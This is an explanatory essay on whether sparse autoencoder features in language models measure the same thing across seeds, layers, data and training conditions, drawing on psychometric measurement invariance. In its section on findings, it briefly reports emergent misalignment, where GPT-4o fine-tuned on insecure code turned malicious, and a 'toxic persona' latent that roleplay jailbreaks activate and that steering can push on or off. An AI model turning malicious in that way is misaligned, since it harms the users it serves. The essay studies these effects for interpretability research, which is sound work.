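# Measurement invariance of sparse autoencoder features across layers, data and training conditions

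## What does a sparse autoencoder measure?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into units simple enough to name. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Papers that use it report, for instance, that a chatbot contains a unit for toxic characters, or that a model's internal activity indicates whether a person is familiar to it.

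Such papers treat the autoencoder as a measuring instrument, which raises the question of whether it would give the same reading under other conditions. Psychologists ask this about questionnaires and intelligence tests. They say a test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way under different conditions, such as in two countries. To ask the same question about an autoencoder, one needs to know its inputs, its outputs, and how researchers use those outputs to make claims about the model.

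### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer ℓ as the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far (leaving out some rescaling):

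h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. In GPT-2 small, each activation is a list of 768 numbers.

An activation usually can't be interpreted one number, or "neuron", at a time, because a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. There is little reason to expect neurons to be easier to interpret in the residual stream, because no operation there singles out the individual axes, so a concept can lie along any direction.

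The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. In a 768-dimensional space, more than 768 directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features' directions are only nearly at right angles, and each neuron takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can have several meanings even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and methods like the autoencoder can find interpretable units where there is no superposition, so finding such units does not by itself confirm the hypothesis.

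### The autoencoder

If each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard equations:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation. The encoder matrix W_enc, with the constants b_enc, gives a score to every latent, a latent being one unit of the autoencoder. There are usually many more latents than numbers in h. The function σ sets most of the scores to zero, and a latent "fires" on a token when its value in z stays above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation: it multiplies each latent's decoder direction (a column of W_dec, normally of length one) by that latent's value, and adds up the results and the constants b_dec. The full set of latents is a dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to make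 this loss small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Neither term measures meaning. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that a whole dataset may span many concepts but a single sentence contains only a few, so the hope is that a code with few active units will line up with concepts.

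Researchers enforce sparsity in several ways, and four are common:

- The ReLU version sets negative scores to zero and penalises the L1 norm, which is the sum of the latent values.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-4, keeps the k largest scores for each token and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n tokens, so that some tokens get more latents than others, and switches to one fixed threshold after training.
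- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes any score below it, and penalises the number of latents that fire.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take an activation with three numbers, h = (3, 1, 1), and a dictionary of four latents with decoder directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Let the encoder use the same directions and set all the constants to zero. Multiplying h by each direction gives the scores 3, 1.4, 1 and 1. TopK with k = 2 keeps the two largest, so z = (3, 1.4, 0, 0). The decoder computes

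ĥ = 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 0.84, 1.12)

which misses h by (0, 0.16, −0.12), a squared error of 0.04. Two active latents have rebuilt the vector almost exactly.

The sparsity rule can change a latent's value even when the directions stay the same. A JumpReLU threshold of 1.2 gives the same result as TopK, but a plain ReLU would let all four latents fire. Silencing the last two requires encoder constants of −1, which also lower the first two values to 2 and 0.4. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that a ReLU autoencoder can prevent false activations by lowering its constants, but that it then underestimates the latents that should fire. The L1 penalty also contributes to this underestimation, because it penalizes large values as well as the number of active latents. The second latent therefore reads 1.4 or 0.4 depending on a design choice unrelated to the language model.

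Real dictionaries are far larger, and their errors matter more. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the real activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4's predictions therefore depend on some of the information the autoencoder leaves out.

### From a dictionary to a finding

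Researchers had noticed that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) found the toxic-character unit while investigating what had changed inside the model. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the model's pre-training text, and obtained 2.1 million latents. They then ran the finished GPT-4o and its fine-tuned copies on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the bad behaviour, and ranked the latents by how much fine-tuning had raised their average value.

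That gave 1,000 candidates. The team tested each one by "steering" the model, which means adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction to the activations while the model was writing. They kept the ten latents that changed the behaviour most. The latent originally ranked tenth had the strongest effect. Adding its direction made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better.

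The team interpreted the latent only afterwards, by collecting the texts that activated it most strongly. These came from WebText, which was not the collection used to train the autoencoder, and from a public set of chatbot conversations. The top web texts were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. The latent also activated on jailbreaks that have the model play a role. The team named it "toxic persona", and the paper's abstract reports that a toxic persona feature controls emergent misalignment.

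Most studies follow roughly this route, though they often assign the label before running the test. A dictionary has too many latents to label by hand, so a language model usually does it. In the basic method Peng and colleagues describe, the model is given texts on which the latent has a high value and texts on which it has a low one, and proposes a concept that the first group shares. A model then marks new texts for that concept, and the researcher checks how well the marks agree with the latent's values. A bad label can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a good score for this unit, although the unit doesn't fire on most uses of the word.

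The two kinds of causal test are steering and ablation. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses steering to test whether a group of latents is sufficient for a behaviour, and ablation to test whether it is necessary. Steering replaces h with h + αd, where d is the decoder direction and α the strength. Ablation removes a latent's contribution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does this by setting the latent's value to zero while holding the reconstruction error fixed, so that nothing else changes at that point in the model.

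A latent that detects a concept well may still steer poorly, so passing one test is a weak guide to passing another. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), AI agents searched a public dictionary of 131,072 latents for the best match to each of 20 concepts. The best agent's choices scored 93 out of 100 at distinguishing texts with the concept from texts without it, close to the 99 scored by latents that experts had picked. At steering, the best agent's choices scored 31 and the experts' 58.

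A latent can also change a model's behaviour under strong steering but have little effect at the values it normally takes. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) found latents in Gemma 2 2B that separate people, films, cities and songs the model knows from ones it does not. Steering with the "unknown" latent made the model decline nearly every question about unknown entities. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) reproduced both results but noted that the original steering coefficient, α, was about twice the length of the whole activation vector. Setting the latent to values it takes on ordinary prompts barely changed the model's tendency to answer. Copying the latent's value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one carried over only a small part of the difference in behaviour.

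So the latent tracks something about familiarity, and a large enough push along its direction produces refusals. But Che and Li's evidence counts against the further claim that the model's refusals normally depend on it.

### Latents belong to the instrument, features to the model

Researchers often use "latent" and "feature" as synonyms, and Peng and colleagues define a feature as a value that the autoencoder outputs. Distinguishing the two terms is safer. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) defines a feature as a concept the model operates on and a latent as a learned direction that *may* encode a feature.

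A latent exists as a row and a column in the autoencoder's two weight matrices, and deleting the autoencoder deletes it. If GPT-4o has a toxic persona feature, that feature was in the model before anyone trained an autoencoder on it and produced latent number 10. The label, the texts and the steering results are evidence that the feature exists, and to publish a feature finding is to claim that this evidence is good enough.

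*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a latent can fail to match a feature of the network. In the example, a network represents three colours and three shapes, each as a separate feature. A dictionary of six latents can learn exactly those features. A dictionary of nine can instead learn one latent for every combination of colour and shape, which is sparser because a blue square then activates one latent instead of two. The blue-square latent would fire on all blue squares and nothing else. Its label would score perfectly, and adding its direction would push the network towards blue squares, even though the network has no blue-square feature, only separate features for blue and square.

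### What could have been different

Dictionary size is one of several choices a researcher has to make before getting any results. The table lists the main ones, with examples from the studies above.

| Condition | Some choices |
|---|---|
| Random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights | Wang and colleagues describe one dictionary; Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 that differ only in seed |
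| Training data | Wang and colleagues: part of GPT-4o's pre-training text; Bussmann and colleagues: OpenWebText, a public web collection |
| Dictionary size | Leask and colleagues: from 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small |
| Sparsity | Bussmann and colleagues: three rules, with k at 16, 32 or 64 for the two that set it directly |
| Layer | Wang and colleagues: the middle of GPT-4o; Gao and colleagues: five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 |
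| Version of the model | Wang and colleagues: the finished GPT-4o and fine-tuned copies; *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*: a base model pooled with copies saved during later training |
| Texts used for labelling | Wang and colleagues: web pages and chatbot conversations |

Researchers have reasons for some of these choices. Gao and colleagues picked a late layer because it should hold many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. But such reasons rarely rule out neighbouring layers, and Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective. The choice of seed is arbitrary, yet dictionaries that differ only in their seed can learn substantially different latents.

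Wang and colleagues could have used another random seed, trained the autoencoder on chat logs, stopped at half a million latents, or looked a few layers further up. A toxic persona latent might have appeared every time, with the same top-activating texts and the same effect on behaviour. It might instead have split into three narrower latents, or not appeared at all. Any published feature finding might likewise depend on such choices.

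## How do psychologists test whether an instrument measures the same thing in different groups?

Suppose a depression questionnaire gives younger patients higher scores than older patients who are just as depressed. Sterner (2025), in *On the Investigation of Measurement Invariance*, points out that a clinic using it would diagnose too many young people and too few older people, and that a researcher comparing the two age groups would get a biased result. Repeating the test would not reveal the problem, because a questionnaire can have excellent reliability, meaning that repeated measurements under the same conditions agree, and still make the same error every time.

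Measurement invariance rules this out. The formal definition goes back to Mellenbergh in 1989 and Meredith in 1993. Sterner, Pargent and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables*, give it in slightly different symbols:

f(y | η, v) = f(y | η)

Here y stands for a person's answers, η for the trait behind them, v for the person's group, and f for a probability distribution. Among people with the same level of the trait, the answers have the same distribution whatever the group. The groups can be ages, countries, years of testing or anything else. (Psychologists call η a latent variable, but unlike an autoencoder's latents it is not part of the instrument.)

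*Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) stresses that invariance makes groups' scores comparable, and that comparable scores may well differ. For example, if older patients really are less depressed, an invariant questionnaire gives them lower scores.

### The factor model and the four levels

Nobody can observe η directly, so psychologists need a model of how it produces answers. The usual one is linear. For each question, or item,

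y = τ + λη + ε

The intercept τ is the average answer of people whose trait level is zero. The loading λ is how far the average answer moves when the trait rises by one unit. The error ε covers everything else that affects the answer. A questionnaire normally has several items per trait, each with its own τ and λ. Leitgöb and colleagues give the example of three items on attitudes to immigration: whether immigrants should be welcome, whether they should get support on arrival, and whether the country should encourage them to come.

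Suppose an item has a loading of 0.8 in two groups, A and B, but an intercept of 2.0 in A and 2.5 in B. People with a trait level of η = 1 then answer 2.8 on average in A and 3.3 in B. The gap is 0.5 at every trait level and comes entirely from the item. An intercept difference can also hide a real difference in the trait. If B's average trait level were 0.625 lower than A's, the two groups would have the same average answer, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

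If the intercepts are instead equal but the loading is 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, a one-unit rise in the trait raises the average answer by 0.8 in A and by 0.4 in B, so the same change in the trait looks half as large in B.

Psychologists distinguish four levels of invariance, following Meredith's work and a 2000 review by Vandenberg and Lance. Each level in the table keeps the equalities of the level above it and adds one more.

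| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of traits, and which items measure which trait | Nothing yet |
| Metric, or weak | The loadings λ | How the trait relates to other variables (covariances and unstandardised regression slopes) |
| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts τ | Group averages of the trait |
| Strict, or residual | The variances of the errors ε | The same as under scalar invariance |

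Under configural invariance, the loadings can still be 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in the other. Metric invariance requires equal loadings, so a one-unit change in the trait moves the answers equally far in both groups. Researchers can then compare, for example, how strongly the trait rises with age in each group. The spurious gap of 0.5 can remain until the intercepts are equal too.

Comparing group averages does not require strict invariance, and most studies do not test for it. It matters more to a clinician judging one patient. If the trait variance is 1, the loading is 0.8 and the error variance is 0.36, the trait accounts for 64% of the variation in the answers. If the error variance is 0.96 instead, the share drops to 40%, and a single answer is much weaker evidence about the person.

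The table also assumes that answers are roughly continuous. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show in *Does strict invariance matter?* that scalar invariance is enough to compare groups' trait averages when the items offer several ordered answers, but not when they are yes-or-no questions.

### Testing the levels

The definition compares people with equal trait levels, and researchers can't pick such people out. But the factor model makes predictions about things they can observe. Let α be the average of the trait in a group and ψ its variance. If the errors are unrelated to one another and to the trait, then

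average of item i = τ_i + λ_i α

covariance of items i and j = λ_i λ_j ψ

where the covariance measures how far two items rise and fall together.

Suppose three items have loadings of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 in group A and 0.8 throughout in group B, and the trait variance ψ is 1 in both. In A, item 1 has a covariance of 0.64 with item 2 and 0.32 with item 3. In B, both covariances are 0.64. The ratio of the first covariance to the second equals λ_2/λ_3, whatever the trait variance, so groups with the same loadings would have the same ratio. The ratio is 2 in A and 1 in B, so no shared set of loadings can fit both groups.

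Multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which Jöreskog introduced in 1971, tests this in steps. The researcher first fits the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each group, and an acceptable fit supports configural invariance. The researcher then refits the model with loadings held equal across groups, and then with intercepts held equal too. Each added constraint can only make the fit worse. If the fit gets only slightly worse, the data support that level of invariance.

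This procedure can only detect items that change relative to other items. It can't distinguish a bias that affects all items in proportion from a real difference between the groups. For example, if every loading in B had been half its value in A, all the covariances would have dropped to a quarter. Equal loadings and a trait with a quarter of the variance would give exactly the same data. Similarly, if every loading is 0.8 and every intercept is 0.5 higher in B, the data look the same as if B's average trait level were 0.625 higher. The procedure also can't test a one-item questionnaire, because there are no other items to compare.

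To decide whether the fit has worsened too much, researchers usually look at two indices. The RMSEA (root mean squared error of approximation) goes up as the fit worsens, and the CFI (comparative fit index) goes down. Under a common rule of thumb, researchers reject equality if either index worsens by 0.01. For tests of the loadings in studies with more than about ten groups, Rutkowski and Svetina proposed looser limits of 0.03 for the RMSEA and 0.02 for the CFI. These numbers come from simulations, and Sterner warns against taking them at face value because the right cutoff depends on the sample size, the complexity of the model and the size of the loadings.

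The alternative is a chi-square test of whether the parameters are exactly equal. In a large sample, this test can reject equality over differences too small to matter, so the methods can disagree. When Sterner, Pargent and colleagues compared 5,852 western and eastern respondents on a scale of moral attitudes, the chi-square test rejected equal loadings, but the change in RMSEA stayed within the usual limits.

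Neither method measures how much the conclusion would change, which is normally what matters. Two other measures come closer. Nye and Drasgow's dMACS expresses an item's non-invariance in standard deviations. Oberski's EPC-interest estimates how much the result of interest, such as the difference between two averages, would change if the researcher dropped an equality constraint.

### When only some items agree

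Survey data rarely support full invariance. One fallback is partial invariance, in which the researcher keeps the equality constraints on a few "anchor" items and lets the rest differ between groups. Byrne and colleagues suggested in 1989 that two anchors may be enough. Leitgöb and colleagues report mixed evidence since then. A few studies found partial invariance insufficient, but Pokropek and colleagues found it sufficient under various conditions in their 2019 simulations.

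Choosing the anchors is the hard part. Suppose two items both have a loading of 0.8, and group B averages the same as group A on item 1 but 0.5 higher on item 2. If item 1 is the anchor, the groups have the same average trait level and item 2 has a higher intercept in B. If item 2 is the anchor, B's average trait level is 0.625 higher and item 1 has a lower intercept in B. Both interpretations fit the averages perfectly. Adding items helps only if researchers assume that most of them are invariant.

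Approximate invariance doesn't require exact equality. In the Bayesian version, the researcher assumes in advance that loadings and intercepts differ only a little between groups. For example, assuming a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.01 puts about 95% of the differences between −0.2 and 0.2. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, this works well when there are many small differences that cancel out. When one item differs a lot, the method pulls that item's estimate towards the average and biases the estimates for items that differ little.

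The alignment method assumes a different pattern, in which most parameters are equal across groups and a few differ greatly. It starts from the unconstrained model and chooses each group's trait average and variance to minimize non-invariance. A short questionnaire gives little evidence about which pattern holds, so choosing between the two methods is partly a guess.

### Tucker's congruence coefficient

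Factor analysis can also be exploratory. The researcher then lets an algorithm find the factors in each sample, and has to work out which factor in one sample corresponds to which in another. A standard measure for this is Tucker's congruence coefficient. If x and y are the loadings of the same items on two factors, then

φ(x, y) = Σ x_i y_i / √(Σ x_i² × Σ y_i²)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two loading vectors, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Researchers use the same calculation to compare the decoder directions of two autoencoders.

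The usual benchmarks for Tucker's congruence coefficient come from a 2006 study by Lorenzo-Seva and ten Berge, who based them on how similar people experienced in factor analysis judged factors to be. Values from 0.85 to 0.94 corresponded to fair similarity, and factors with values above 0.95 could be considered equal. In *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020) call the interpretation of the coefficient quite arbitrary.

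The coefficient doesn't depend on the overall size of the loadings. Loadings of (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) have a congruence of exactly 1, although every item responds half as strongly in the second case. A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out the loading difference that made a real change look half as large.

Unrelated factors can also score fairly high, because loadings are often all or nearly all positive, which makes the two vectors point in broadly the same direction. For example, the loadings (0.8, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.8) differ sharply on two of the three items, but their congruence is still 0.69. Korth and Tucker (1975), in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*, ran simulations to find which values arise by chance. Such a value is a null baseline, the score a comparison would give if the factors had no real similarity.

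But genuine matches can score low. Lovik and colleagues drew 1,000 overlapping samples from one personality survey of 7,533 people and ran the same five-factor analysis on each. In 449 samples, the factors came out in a different order than in the first sample. Some correct pairs had a congruence as low as 0.47, and a cutoff of 0.80 would have discarded many correct pairs.

Negative loadings were part of the cause, so the team tried a version of the coefficient that takes the absolute value of each product. The two versions produced different matches in 3,923 cases, and the new version was right in all but one. But its scores are never lower than the original's, so it raises the null baseline too.

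### Does a comparison need invariance?

Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues found in *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* that psychologists seldom report invariance tests. Some researchers think the tests matter less than their advocates claim. The political scientist Christian Welzel, in a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, objected that the tests assess only how a questionnaire's items relate to one another, so they can disqualify a measure that is strongly related to everything it should be. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2022) went further in *Against the Mainstream*, calling non-invariance an arithmetic artefact of comparing groups with very different averages on scales that have fixed ends.

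On a scale from 1 to 7, a group with an average of 4 can have a variance of up to (7 − 4) × (4 − 1) = 9. A group with an average of 6.8 can have a variance of at most 0.2 × 5.8 = 1.16, because nearly everyone must have answered 7. With so little variation, the items can't covary much, and the loadings shrink. A trait on which countries differ greatly is therefore more likely to fail the invariance test than one on which they hardly differ.

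This is a good reason not to assume that every failure means people understood the questions differently. The failure is still a problem for anyone comparing changes between the two groups, because a one-unit change in the trait moves the answers less near the top of the scale.

According to Sterner's summary of their argument, Funder and Gardiner (2024) would also judge a measure by outside evidence. They cite the World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by their answers to a single question. Researchers can't run the usual invariance tests on one question, but the answers correlate with other measures of well-being.

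Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that this kind of validation already assumes comparability. Sterner gives the example of happiness correlating more strongly with health in one country than in another. Unless the happiness question works the same way in both countries, we can't tell whether the difference concerns happiness or only the question. Equal correlations wouldn't show that the answers are comparable either, because adding 0.5 to every answer in group B, as in the intercept example, leaves every correlation within B unchanged.

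Correlations with an outside variable across many countries are more informative. Random shifts in the intercepts would weaken such a correlation, so a strong one is some evidence that the overall ranking of countries is sound, unless the shifts also correlate with that variable. It is much weaker evidence about the gap between any two countries.

Bratt argues in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison. Using data on social and political trust from 546,954 people in 39 countries, Bratt found that simple country averages were practically indistinguishable from scores based on approximate invariance.

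Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) reject the requirement on other grounds. According to Sterner, they argue that a construct's definition may imply that some items work differently in different groups, and that removing those items would make the measure less valid. They also object that researchers who rely on partial invariance may compare each pair of countries on a different set of items.

Sterner fully accepts the objection to partial invariance and agrees that statistics alone should not decide which items to keep. But Sterner argues that if an item works differently across groups, the model should include that difference. Sterner also worries that researchers will treat Robitzsch and Lüdtke's paper as permission to ignore the problem. A 2024 study of eating and body image in Chinese men and women found that scalar invariance did not hold, cited Robitzsch and Lüdtke, and continued its analyses.

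The critics are right that a failed test does not by itself make a comparison worthless. But they have not shown how to compare group averages without assuming something about the intercepts, and a researcher who skips the test makes that assumption without checking it.

### Non-invariance as a causal question

When invariance fails, the standard test doesn't show why. Sterner, Pargent and colleagues propose including possible reasons in the analysis, starting with a diagram of what researchers think causes what. Invariance holds if the group can affect the answers only through the trait. Any other path from group to answers, such as one through age or a habit of agreeing with every statement, is a possible explanation of non-invariance that researchers can add to the model.

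The team simulated a case with two regions and a five-item scale for impartial beneficence, the attitude that no individual is more important than another. Every item followed the equation

y = (0.6 + 0.3 × age) × η + ε

with age in standardised units, so the loading grew as people got older. Region had no effect of its own on the items. But people in the second region were half a standard deviation older on average, which made the average loading 0.6 in one region and 0.75 in the other.

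The standard test found that the loadings differed between the regions, with a rise in RMSEA of 0.028. A researcher might have attributed this difference to culture. The team then fitted a more flexible model, in which both age and region could change the loadings and intercepts. They estimated the effect of age on the loadings at around 0.3 and found no effect of region.

Real answers to the same scale gave the opposite result. Age had no effect, and region mainly changed the intercepts, which were higher in the west for three items and lower for one. This analysis demonstrates the method rather than a cultural difference, because the team created an age gap by keeping only those western respondents who were over 30. The standard test detected non-invariance in both cases but could not have distinguished between them. The flexible model could, but it can only consider causes that the researcher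 has thought of and measured.

Researchers may be able to keep a non-invariant scale once they know what causes the non-invariance. *Does Acquiescence Disagree with Measurement Invariance Testing?* (2023) considers acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content. If acquiescence is the only source of non-invariance, the paper recommends modelling it instead of worrying about the scale.

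Comparisons over time are harder, because whatever changes the trait may also change how the items relate to it. Sterner describes a depression questionnaire with an item on physical pain. Psychotherapy may reduce the pain by reducing the depression. If the patient also takes medication for the pain, the answer to that item changes for a reason unrelated to depression, so the item no longer measures depression as it did before treatment.

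Therapy may change how patients answer. Fokkema and colleagues found in 2013 that scores after treatment seemed to overestimate depressive symptoms and contained less measurement error. Comparing scores from before and after treatment could therefore make the therapy look less effective than it was. One possible reason for the change is that patients had become better at understanding and judging their own symptoms.

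## What would an invariance test of a feature require?

An invariance test needs a rule for deciding whether a feature found under one condition is also present under another. For example, if Wang and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on chat logs, they would need a rule for deciding whether it also contained the toxic persona latent. Psychologists' four levels of invariance translate fairly well if we treat the latent as the questionnaire item, its value as the answer and the feature as the trait.

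| Level | What must agree | How the toxic persona latent could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The second dictionary contains a counterpart | It has no such latent, or has three narrower ones |
| Metric | The counterpart's direction | The direction mixes toxic speech with ordinary swearing |
| Scalar | The counterpart's firing threshold and baseline value | The counterpart fires only on the most extreme speech |
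| Strict | The counterpart's unexplained error | Its value varies more between equally toxic texts |

A latent's direction gives only part of the information in a loading, because two latents with the same direction can activate by different amounts. For example, one latent might have activations of 2, 4 and 6 on three texts while its counterpart has activations of 1, 2 and 3. Wang and colleagues' ranking by average increase would have placed the counterpart lower for a reason unrelated to GPT-4o. A metric test should therefore also compare the size of the activations.

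Thresholds matter for claims about how often a model uses a concept. Suppose that in each of two conditions, a feature's strength on a token is 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5, each equally often. A latent with a threshold of 1 in the first condition fires on two thirds of the tokens, and a latent with a threshold of 2 in the second fires on one third. Anyone comparing the firing rates would wrongly conclude the concept is half as common in the second condition.

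*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two measures that help test the lower levels. It pairs latents by direction, then computes how much their firing overlaps (the number of cases where both fire divided by the number where at least one does) and how much their values differ. In the threshold example, the overlap is only 0.5 even if the directions are identical.

### The same causal effect

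An invariance test should require a latent's counterpart to have the same causal effect. Researchers can steer a language model with its latents, and many findings about features depend on the result. Psychometrics has no such requirement, because editing people's answers to a depression questionnaire doesn't make them more depressed.

If two latents at the same layer of the same model have exactly the same decoder direction, steering with either one must have the same effect, because it adds the same vector. Ablating them can still have different effects, because ablation removes the direction multiplied by the latent's value, which can differ between the two. When the directions are only roughly the same, or the model has changed, matching effects aren't guaranteed for either steering or ablation.

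*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) checked latents against features known in advance. In an excellent autoencoder, 9% of the features it seemed to have recovered had no causal effect, compared with up to 77% in a degraded one. Some of these inert latents matched the known direction with a cosine of almost exactly 1.

Agreement between seeds also doesn't show that a feature affects the model more than a random one would. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* studied a network that forecasts the volatility implied by option prices, and found five families of concepts that were stable across seeds. When the researchers intervened on single latents, only the family for moneyness (how an option's strike price compares with the asset's current price) had larger effects than matched random latents.

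### One fixed dictionary, or a new one in each condition

A researcher can apply one dictionary to new texts or to a changed model, or can train a new dictionary in each condition.

A fixed dictionary keeps the same latents in every condition, just as a questionnaire keeps the same items in every country. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran a frozen autoencoder on clean prompts and on copies altered with, for example, irrelevant context or noisy punctuation, and compared which latents fired. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) changed the model instead of the prompts, and used published dictionaries to study quantised models, which store their weights less precisely.

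When the dictionary is fixed, retraining it can't explain a change in the readings. Instead, the model may represent the concept differently, or the dictionary may no longer fit the model's activations. A large rise in reconstruction error would suggest a poor fit. A fixed dictionary also can't be used to detect a feature for which it has no latent.

A dictionary trained on one model also does not always work on another. *Features of SAEs are universal* compared pairs of transformers that differed only in their training seed. Their residual streams appeared to differ by a random rotation, and an autoencoder trained on one model failed badly on the other's activations.

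Fixing the dictionary doesn't make the results reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin repeated the tests in SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for autoencoders, on the same autoencoder with different evaluation seeds. Chanin also compared the scores with the ground truth on synthetic autoencoders, and advises against using two of the suite's metrics at all, both of which measure the effect of ablating selected latents.

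Training a new dictionary in each condition tests more, because it rebuilds the instrument each time. The analogy with questionnaires fails here, because two separately trained dictionaries have no items in common. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling an autoencoder's latents doesn't change the function it computes. The numbering of latents therefore has no meaning, and researchers have to match latents across the dictionaries before they can test any level of invariance.

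Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, define what a perfect correspondence would be. Two dictionaries are equivalent if reordering and rescaling the latents turns one into the other:

A′ = A P D

A and A′ hold the decoder directions, P reorders them, and D multiplies each by a nonzero number. That number can be negative, so Song and colleagues ignore the sign of the cosine when comparing directions. This is risky for ordinary latents. Their values can't be negative, so a latent with the opposite direction pushes the model the opposite way, but it would count as a perfect match.

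### Finding the counterparts

Take two dictionaries, A and B, with four latents each. The table gives the cosines between their decoder directions.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| A4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The simplest method is to match each A latent to its nearest neighbour in B, the largest number in its row. A1 and A2 both go to B1, A3 goes to B3 and A4 to B4. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, only the first three latents have a match, so the match rate is 75%. Matching from B to A lowers the rate to 50%, because only B1 and B3 have a match. B2's nearest neighbour is A2, at 0.60.

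One-to-one assignment removes this asymmetry by using each latent only once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total cosine. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2, and so on, for a total of 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.75 + 0.30 = 2.60. Giving B1 to A2 instead would raise A2's cosine by 0.20 but lower A1's to 0.30, for a total of 2.15. In the best assignment, A2 has a cosine of only 0.60, so the match rate is 50%. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. For dictionaries of 65,536 latents, one comparison took Song and colleagues a few hours.

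Paulo and Belrose add a stricter condition. They run the algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder vectors, and count a pair only if both runs choose it and both cosines are at least 0.7. Suppose the encoder run chooses the same pairs, but with a cosine of 0.90 for A1 and B1 and 0.55 for A3 and B3. Then only A1 still has a match, and the rate falls to 25%.

So the same two dictionaries have a match rate of 75%, 50% or 25%, depending on these choices. On real dictionaries, the first choice, between nearest neighbours and the Hungarian algorithm, matters little. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same result from both, and Gerasimov and colleagues found an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of latents that the two methods matched.

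The encoder condition can make a large difference. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied several measures to the same autoencoders, trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setup, 48% of the latents had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some latent in the other dictionary, but only 1.7% met Paulo and Belrose's full condition.

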